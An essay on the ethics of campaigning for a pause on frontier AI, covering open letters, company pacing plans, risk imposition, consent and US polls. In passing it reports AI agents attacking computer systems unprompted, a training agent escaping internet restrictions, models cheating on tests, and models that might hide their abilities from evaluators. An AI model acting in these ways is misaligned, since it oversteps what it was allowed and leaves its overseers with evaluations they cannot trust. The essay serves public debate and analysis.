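# The Ethics of Campaigning for a Pause on Frontier AI

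## What a pause would be, and who has asked for one

A pause on frontier AI would halt the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023. They fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control, or that give too many people the means to carry out large-scale attacks. Some think the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Opponents argue that a halt would delay benefits, above all in medicine, and that rivals might not stop. In 2026 people inside the industry, first employees and then chief executives, began to ask for slower development, though usually on terms quite different from the campaigners'.

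Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce their successors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it. Because the frontier moves, a rule needs a firmer definition than "most capable", and legislators have supplied some. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes the term "frontier models" from a California statute and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act. Another common proposal is to use the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of how powerful the resulting model will be.

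Companies build a frontier model in stages, and a pause could apply to any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training software rewards its successes. The company then tests the model, lets its own staff use it, and releases it. If development paused, the models people already use would keep running.

### Four demands

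People use "pause" for anything from a prohibition to a mild delay. The demands differ in what would stop, for how long, and what would end the pause.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Development of systems more capable than those that exist | A set time, or until a condition holds | The date arrives, or the condition holds |
| Pacing | Nothing; capabilities improve more slowly | As long as the limits stay in force | A decision to relax the limits |
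| Conditional pause | Nothing yet; development stops only if a stated danger threshold is reached | Until developers show that going on is safe | The showing of safety |
| Ban | Whatever the prohibition names | No end date | Repeal, or conditions that the ban itself names |

A pause and a ban are less distinct than the table suggests. A pause "until we know it is safe" and a ban "unless we know it is safe" could be word for word the same law. The main difference is that someone who asks for a pause expects development to resume, while someone who asks for a ban thinks the technology should stay unbuilt unless somebody makes the case for it. Another difference is that most proposed bans concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas a pause would stop the next model.

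A conditional pause can also amount to an immediate pause if its threshold is low enough, or to no pause at all if the threshold is high enough. So it matters a great deal who sets the threshold and who decides whether a model has reached it.

### The public appeals

The best-known demand for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published it in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wanted independent audits before training, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

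By the three questions, this was plainly a pause. It had a named model as its ceiling and a time limit, although the words "at least" made the end date slightly unclear. No general pause followed, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite halt because he thought it might take decades to work out how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

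PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, proposes a pause with no fixed end date. Its members want a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, at least until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. They propose an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under their plan, developers could train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and could deploy one only after establishing that it had no dangerous capabilities. Such a guarantee would be hard to give, and if no developer ever managed it, the halt would be permanent.

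In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Bengio, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual because even a method proven safe would not be enough if people still did not want superintelligence built. The proposal is a ban, since it has no end date and targets a specific technology. It is in one way milder than the 2023 letter, because companies could keep training better models as long as these fell short of superintelligence. Critics object that nobody has drawn a precise line between advanced AI and superintelligence,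 so a developer cannot tell which training runs the law forbids.

### What the companies have asked for, and what they have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. They did not ask for a pause itself, so signing the statement does not by itself show support for one. Some signatories added comments, which differed in emphasis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race, while Ilya Sutskever,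 who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed too, and went further on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to list its shares. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

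His proposal had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain perhaps a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thought that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Karpf reported that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably.

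On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and said he believes safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Yet the law Amodei sketches in the same essay would stop training in some cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its elements, which include mandatory testing by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a model's release or its training inside the company, and capability thresholds that would hold back any model without matching gains in safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was more enthusiastic about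 such training pauses than about limits on computing power, because they reward companies for building safer technology. He suggested that a federal body could decide when to impose one. In the terms used here, that is a conditional pause. Amodei rejects a general halt that would start now, whatever the models turn out to be like. His position is therefore closer to the campaigners' than the phrase "infeasible and undesirable" suggests, but not as close as the word "pause" in the headlines implies.

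The sketched law also includes pacing in the strict sense, a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to commercial pressure. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and had held back general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. No incident prompted the delay in pretraining.

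On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal fits none of the four demands well, but is closest to a ban above a moving capability threshold. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described the limits as evolving.

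By then, OpenAI had twice stopped some of its work. It announced the first halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, and with early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack in the company's safety rules, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold longer, until smaller runs and tests gave more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It also told staff to pause any activity that set off a top-priority security alert if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

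The second halt, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

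Neither halt was a pause on frontier AI as campaigners mean it. One company stopped while its competitors carried on, and the three questions don't cover who stops. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the whole industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". The halts looked more like a conditional pause, with a trigger, a stop and a list of things to fix before work resumed. But the trigger was mainly an accident, not the preset threshold that a true conditional pause would use, and OpenAI judged for itself when it was ready to resume. Still, the halts are evidence that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work at short notice, which people could only speculate about in 2023.

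### How governments have responded

No government has ordered a pause or banned superintelligence, but legislators have proposed bans. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

President Trump has opposed slowing down, and by Parekh's account the US government called Amodei's September proposal a hoax. But the administration has not refused all oversight. Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents and with an accord that recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. American policy may shift after the midterm elections of November 2026. Johnson noted that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised in September to make AI regulation a top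 priority. An agreement between countries looks harder. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be more difficult than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

### Credence and expected value

Much of the argument over a pause uses two ideas from decision theory. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what she knows. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

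A traveller can reach the airport by bus for £5 or by taxi for £30. The taxi is certain to arrive in time, but she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the bus will make her miss her flight, and a new ticket would cost her £200. The expected cost of the bus is £5 plus a tenth of £200, or £25, so she should take the bus. If she thought the chance was 20 per cent, the expected cost would be £45 and she should take the taxi. At 12.5 per cent, the two options have the same expected cost.

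Two travellers who agree about every price can thus choose differently and both reason correctly. People who disagree about a pause may likewise differ in how likely they think frontier AI is to end in disaster, or in how bad they think a delay to its benefits would be, and it helps to know which. The airport case is easier than AI because the traveller can look up how often the bus is late.

### The policy and the campaign

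Judging whether a pause would be good policy means comparing how the world would go with it and without it. Whether it is right to campaign for one is a separate question about a person's actions, because a campaigner does not choose the policy. She chooses to make speeches, raise money and organise marches, which may bring about the pause she wants, a different one, or nothing.

Suppose a campaigner values a worldwide, well-policed pause at +100, on a scale where carrying on as now counts as 0. She thinks her campaign has a 5 per cent chance of bringing that about and a 40 per cent chance of producing a halt only in her own country. She values the second outcome at −20, because her country's developers are the most careful and less careful rivals abroad would take the lead. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected value of her campaign is 0.05 × 100 + 0.40 × (−20) + 0.55 × 0 = −3. Although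 she is right that the worldwide pause would be very good, by her own figures the campaign does more harm than good in expectation.

She could still campaign, but for a halt that takes effect only when the other leading countries join. Suppose this cuts the chance of a one-country halt to 20 per cent and leaves the other figures unchanged. The sum is then 5 − 4, or +1, even though her opinion of the pause is the same.

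A calculation of this kind also doesn't settle everything about the campaign. If a campaigner wins a pause by lying to people, she has wronged them even if the pause saves lives. If she reads the evidence carefully, reports it honestly and argues for a pause that turns out badly, the policy was a mistake, but it is much less clear that she was wrong to ask for it.

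## Exposing people to a risk they have not agreed to

Many people who want a pause start from the complaint that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives without asking, rather than by weighing the pause's costs and benefits. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

1. The developers of frontier AI expose everyone alive to a chance of death.
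2. The people they expose have not agreed to it.
3. Imposing a grave risk on people without their agreement needs a special justification.
4. The developers have not supplied one.
5. So the people they expose may demand that they stop.

The conclusion is about what people are entitled to demand. Someone could accept every step and still expect a pause to turn out badly.

### The taxi and the bridge

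The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the case with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four of you. Almost anyone would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, whose company was then about to release GPT-5.

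Häggström grants that the two cases differ in three ways. The passengers know the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model. The stakes in the AI case are far larger, since GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, and might kill eight billion people instead of four. Unlike Altman, the taxi driver asks the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

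Häggström is plainly right about whether people are asked, but the other two differences are less one-sided. An unknown probability may be well below 1 per cent as easily as above it. He also chose a benefit so small that nobody would risk death for it, whereas people might take that risk for a cure for a fatal disease. The taxi example also favours waiting in a way he does not mention, because the bridge will come down and everyone can then cross safely. A pause does not guarantee safety, because researchers may reach the end of it without knowing how to make the next system safe.

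OpenAI released GPT-5 that same month and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show that the company was entitled to take the risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it, although there is a 50 per cent chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds, but most of us would still say that she acted wrongly. A long run of uneventful releases is still some evidence about the size of the danger, and critics ought to count it. It is weaker evidence about the next model if that model can do things its predecessors could not.

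People who think the danger is practically zero will reject the complaint at its first step. The heads of the companies can't easily do so. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei, by Häggström's account, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Even someone who feels sure that a system is harmless may need better evidence than usual when so much depends on it. Hansson imagines that he has checked a revolver, found it empty, and would happily say he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse.

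Scientists have taken such decisions without the public before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they called further work on it "highly desirable". The project went ahead with its first test in July 1945. Häggström found similar wording in the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises the same issue about a particle collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Theoretical physicists and administrators set the criteria for going ahead, without representatives of the public or professionals in risk management.

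### The Faust parameter

The highest acceptable chance of disaster can't be zero. Häggström would not object to a driving manoeuvre with one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of killing him, since crossing the street is far more dangerous. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is a harder case. It comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks is an awful lot for a single product, but he is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses and does not treat this figure as decisive.

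In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Aaronson defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. The name refers to Faust, the scholar who trades his soul for knowledge. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, admitted that his own parameter might be as high as 2 per cent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction a person would tolerate before wanting AI development halted. He does not give his own figure but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

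The parameter is the risk a person would accept, but some readers took it for a forecast. In March, Aaronson gave a separate estimate in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent as well. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going on "with extreme caution". *On being wrong about AI* later explained that the 2 per cent covered only the classic story of a machine that pursues some pointless goal, such as making paperclips, at everyone's expense. Aaronson thought an existential catastrophe with AI somewhere among its causes much more likely. The bargain should be weighed against only the danger that AI adds to what people would face anyway, and none of these figures measures that.

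Since a pause would leave existing systems running, some of the answers Aaronson wanted might come without a further gamble.

Häggström points out that if a 2 per cent risk of extinction is tolerable for GPT-5, it is presumably also tolerable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Suppose each release carries a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, whatever happened at earlier releases. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 82 per cent after ten releases, 67 per cent after twenty and 49 per cent after 35. At that point humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive, which nobody who set her limit at 2 per cent meant to agree to. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2 per cent, she would have to limit each one to about 0.06 per cent, or one chance in 1,700.

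The arithmetic depends on the risk from each release being independent of the others, and it may not be. The methods developers use to make their models safe might either work for all 35 or fail for all 35. In that case the first release would show which, and the total risk would stay at 2 per cent. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, although the total could be higher than the simple sum suggests if later models are more dangerous than earlier ones. Either way, a company has to set a limit on risk for the whole series of models, and not just the next one, because the whole series is what it is asking others to bear.

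People also differ in how much risk they would accept, so setting a limit means choosing whose to use. Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that catastrophe would also kill his neighbour, who might accept only a one-in-a-million risk, or none.

### What it would mean to agree

The rule of informed consent requires a doctor to tell a patient what an operation may do to her and to let her refuse it. The rule gained prominence in research on human subjects as a response to abuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces one influential statement of it to the Nuremberg Code, which was written in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments.

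The rule is hard to apply to eight billion people, for a reason Häggström takes from Hansson. If each person could veto any project that affects her, hardly any large project could go ahead, and the technical progress that has made societies rich would stop. Hansson writes in his 2004 paper that you could stop me from driving in your town, I could stop you from heating your house with coal, and between us we would create "a society of stalemates". But if a majority could overrule each person's veto, she would lose the right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent.

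A veto is also inadequate for people who want to do more than accept or reject a proposal. A patient is usually content with that choice when her surgeon proposes an operation, but citizens may want a say in what the companies propose, such as whether they build general systems at all or only specialised ones.

If the complaint means that every person must agree to the risk, it rules out nearly every past technology. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. A campaigner can answer that none of those threatened to kill everybody, but then her argument depends on the size of the risk, and the lack of individual consent adds little.

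Häggström would require collective consent rather than give each individual a veto. In 2025 he wanted elections in which the risks of AI were at the centre of the campaign and voters understood the subject. He thought this necessary even if no catastrophe occurred, because the companies' plans would transform work and society. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he said that no one should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

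This is a reasonable thing to ask for, but calling it "consent" overstates it. If 60 per cent of humanity voted to go ahead, the other 40 per cent would face the danger against their will. They might have to accept the result because the procedure was fair, as people accept taxes they voted against, but then the fairness of the procedure would justify the risk, rather than their consent. It is also unclear which institution could consent on everyone's behalf. Finally, the public might say yes. A campaigner who objects only that nobody asked would then have no case left, so she needs other objections too.

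Another reply is that people would agree to the risk if asked properly, though predictions on either side are guesses. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, because they already risk death every day for lesser pleasures. Häggström expects the average person to respond with an obscenity, even if offered a life of a thousand years in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

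Philosophers have tried to make such guesses more disciplined. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it, or how likely they were to get any given place. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi gave the same people an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would maximise expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) finds that neither device helps much with real risks, where people are ignorant of quite different things. It is also odd to appeal to what people would say when they can answer for themselves, just as a doctor may presume that an unconscious patient wants treatment but has to ask one who is awake.

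### Ordinary risks and fair exchanges

Decker argues that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself, because acceptable everyday activities do it too. When we drive to work we may run somebody over, and when we talk to people we may give them the flu. He thinks that anyone who starts to argue about the numbers has already conceded that only consequences matter.

A strict right not to be put at risk would forbid all ordinary activity, a difficulty known as the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions. The first is that a risk violates a person's rights only above some threshold of probability. The second is that people may impose risks if they compensate anyone harmed. The paper finds serious practical problems with both. The objection to a threshold goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that theories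 of rights do not excuse small thefts. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it is hard to say on what principle imposing a small risk of death does not.

For frontier AI, the lack of an exact threshold may not matter very much, because a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody is too high wherever the threshold lies. At one in a million the objection has much more force, and the dispute there is about the size of the risk. Decker is right that a theory of rights has to take probabilities into account somewhere. But a person can accept that a right gives way when the danger is slight without accepting that only the total of gains and losses matters. She can still refuse to let somebody else's gain outweigh a large danger to her.

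Compensation helps even less. Endörfer argues that requiring payment for harm is likely to be an important part of any compromise that lets highly beneficial but risky activities continue. Motorists carry insurance for this reason, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

Hansson has a more promising answer. He starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it, and he considers several rules for what could override it. If it were enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, a factory could poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained more than the neighbours lost. If each risk had to bring a greater benefit to the person exposed to it, strangers could not drive past that person's house. But people can trade risks, as when I accept the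 danger from your car in exchange for your accepting the danger from mine. They can also trade different kinds of risk. If you live beside a factory whose product I use, and I live beside one whose product you use, we may both be better off.

Such a system can still be unfair. In Hansson's example, one class of workers lives in safety and comfort, while another does the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that we may expose a person to a risk only within a system of shared risks that is fair and that leaves her better off. Under this rule, whoever imposes a risk must give sufficient reasons why a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, should be exposed to it, not just show that the risk is worth running in general.

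The rule is hard to apply to frontier AI. A farmer who has never used a chatbot runs the same risk of extinction as the head of OpenAI, but she imposes no comparable risk on him, and the shareholders will collect far more of the profit than she will. But the developers also face the danger they impose on others. And if AI did produce cures for the diseases that kill most people, the farmer might gain more than she risked. Whether the system works to her advantage depends on how great the danger is and how widely the cures would spread. Her age matters too, since at eighty she would have fewer years to lose and less time to wait for a cure.

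The developers have given several justifications for the risk, including the medical benefits and the danger of letting authoritarian states build AI first. Häggström objects that they have not shown the risk to be small, which he thinks is their job and not their critics'. He doubts that their safety tests could show this, because no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might pretend to be less able than it is. The staff who run the tests are also exposed to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

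Häggström also considers the excuse that if one company stops, another will do the same work. He treats this as an explanation of the companies' behaviour, not a defence of it. The excuse has some force for a single company, whose withdrawal might leave everyone in nearly as much danger as before. But it has no force against a general pause, which would require all the companies to stop.

### The people a pause would harm

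Now suppose the taxi is taking a passenger who is having a heart attack to a hospital, and a five-minute delay would raise her chance of dying by 10 percentage points. Jumping the gap would raise the chance of death by one point for each of the four people in the car. Waiting adds 0.1 expected deaths and jumping adds 0.04, so a driver who wanted only to save lives would jump. The patient would want him to, and the other two passengers might well agree if they were her relatives, but strangers sharing the cab could reasonably say no.

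A pause would also expose people to a risk they have not agreed to, especially the gravely ill. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to critics' comparison of AI to Russian roulette because it implies that humanity would be safe if it stopped playing. He prefers to compare AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine, the old and the sick soonest, and superintelligence might bring that advance. A pause would take away their chance of it for as long as it lasted. People disagree about how many would die because of a delay, but the objection does not depend on the number being large.

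One weakness of the surgical comparison is that a patient decides about his own operation, whereas superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused the risk. Häggström complains that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". But his complaint does not resolve the case of people who would choose to take the risk and whom a pause would prevent from doing so.

Hansson's work even contains an argument in her favour. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would have a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Sending in the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson holds that a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it is unfair to put so much risk on one person. During a pause,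 the gravely ill bear the concentrated risk.

Whether we assess the losses before or after they occur also matters. Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, and *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) discusses whether they should judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out for that person. Beforehand, a healthy woman of thirty faces only a small chance that a two-year pause will make her miss a cure she needs. Afterwards, particular people may have died of diseases that AI would have cured by then, even if nobody can identify them. A pause that is justifiable to the healthy woman may not be justifiable to them.

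The usual reply is that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit. If the driver waits and the patient dies, she dies of her heart condition, but if he jumps and the car falls into the canal, he has killed two strangers who told him not to. Most people see a moral difference here, and it gives the strangers a stronger claim on the driver than the patient has, though her claim still counts. If the chance of a crash were one in a billion, a stranger who insisted on waiting would be behaving very badly.

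A legal pause is more like a police officer stopping a willing driver with a willing patient in the back than like a driver who decides to wait. A man who blocks the road so that the pharmacist can't reach his neighbour comes much closer to harming her than one who merely withholds a benefit by not bringing her medicine himself. Aaronson asks by what right anyone would take generative AI away now that the world has seen what it can do, and he points out that restricting a technology generally takes government force.

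Police may nevertheless stop a van with faulty brakes, even when it is carrying medicine, if the brakes are bad enough. The patient has a claim to be helped, but not by a van that may kill pedestrians. Similarly, campaigners can use the distinction between causing harm and withholding a benefit to answer the objection on behalf of the sick only if frontier AI is a grave danger to everyone else, because a pause wrongs the sick if the danger is slight.

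A pause that a legislature enacts after open debate would have some collective consent behind it, which is more than most training runs have. Sick people in that country could vote but not block the pause, and patients abroad would have no say. The campaigner does not impose the pause on any of them, since voters and legislators may turn down her request, but if they grant it, she shares responsibility for what patients lose. She can reduce that loss by asking, as PauseAI does, for a halt to only the most powerful general systems, which would let work on specialised medical AI continue. This would not satisfy Bostrom, because the cures he has in mind would come from superintelligence.

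## Whether the public should decide

Campaigners often say that the future of AI should be a public question. Some mean that companies should tell the public what they are building and how dangerous it may be. Others want companies or governments to consult the public before acting, and still others want the public itself to decide. A majority vote wouldn't mean that the losing side had consented, but it might still be a fair way to decide whether to take a risk that everyone shares.

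Suppose a gas company wants to run a pipeline under a school. The town could make the company publish its safety report, let parents object at a hearing, or put the route to a vote. Even after a hearing, the council could approve the pipeline over the parents' objections. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers similar milestones for organisations that make decisions about AI, and tools for judging how democratic their efforts are.

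### Telling, asking and deciding

The case for telling people is the simplest. Everyone will live with the results of frontier AI, and people need information to prepare for them or vote sensibly about them. Companies do not always volunteer what they know. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, discusses the Hugging Face incident in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). OpenAI admitted in its report on the incident that models had cheated on tests before, but the problem came to light only when they harmed another company.

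Consulting people makes sense because the choice depends on values as well as facts. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely a model is to escape its developers' control, but she has no special knowledge of how much of that risk is worth taking. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that the best speed for developing superintelligence depends on how much a person cares that the benefits arrive in time for people now alive. Two people who agree on every technical forecast might therefore want different speeds. One who badly wants a very long life may be in a hurry, while one who cares little about distant years may prefer to wait until she is almost dead, since the arrival of superintelligence could be dangerous.

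People who want the public to decide usually start by arguing that the companies lack the authority to do so. Sam Altman said in October 2026 that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for them. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected him to make that choice and believes that most people would refuse the trade if they had any say. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) compares the companies to framers of a constitution who have left out the citizens. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, states the principle most broadly: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room."

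That principle is too strong as stated. Interest rates affect everyone with a job or a mortgage, and in most rich countries a central bank sets them without asking the public. But legislators gave the central bank that power and can take it back, whereas no legislature has authorised AI companies to decide how much danger the world should bear. A company can reply that it needs no authorisation, because people in a free country may build whatever the law doesn't forbid. But governments require licences for nuclear power stations, because an accident could harm people who never bought the electricity.

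An elected leader has arguably already decided. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" and rejected a slowdown. His supporters could say that the American public decided by electing him. But frontier AI was hardly an issue in the 2024 election, and people outside the United States had no vote in it.

Like anyone else, a campaigner may try to persuade her fellow citizens and their representatives without waiting for a referendum, and if she does it honestly they will be better informed. She can believe a pause would be good and still want legislators to decide. But if she says the people should decide, she has to treat a vote against a pause as legitimate. She may keep arguing afterwards, as political parties do when they lose.

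### What Americans tell pollsters

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | Too quickly 59, about right 33, too slowly 6 |
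| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop 12, slow down 43, keep the current pace 37, speed up 7 |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30, slow down 47, current pace 14, faster 5 |
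| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64, about right 27, not fast enough 8 |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71, about right 21, too slowly 1 |

The polls leave little doubt that most Americans are uneasy about the speed of AI, but they show much weaker support for a pause. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". Slowing, which this report calls pacing, was the most popular answer in that poll, and only 12 per cent chose stopping.

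A week later, 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose stopping. In all, 77 per cent wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55 per cent in the CBS poll. The margins of error were 3.5 and 2.5 points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and a stop that would last only until their safety could be evaluated, which sounds more reasonable than a halt with no stated purpose or end. The pollsters may also have reached somewhat different people, and OpenAI's second halt began between the two polls, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

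Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. This is the best figure a campaigner could quote, but it combines two things that people may oppose for different reasons. Someone who dislikes the data centre being built beside his farm could support the pause without having any view about superintelligence.

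People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about something other than catastrophe, such as losing their jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll that used a panel recruited by random sampling. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, put the loss of jobs first, including his own. He might prefer a law that kept human drivers on the road to a halt in AI training.

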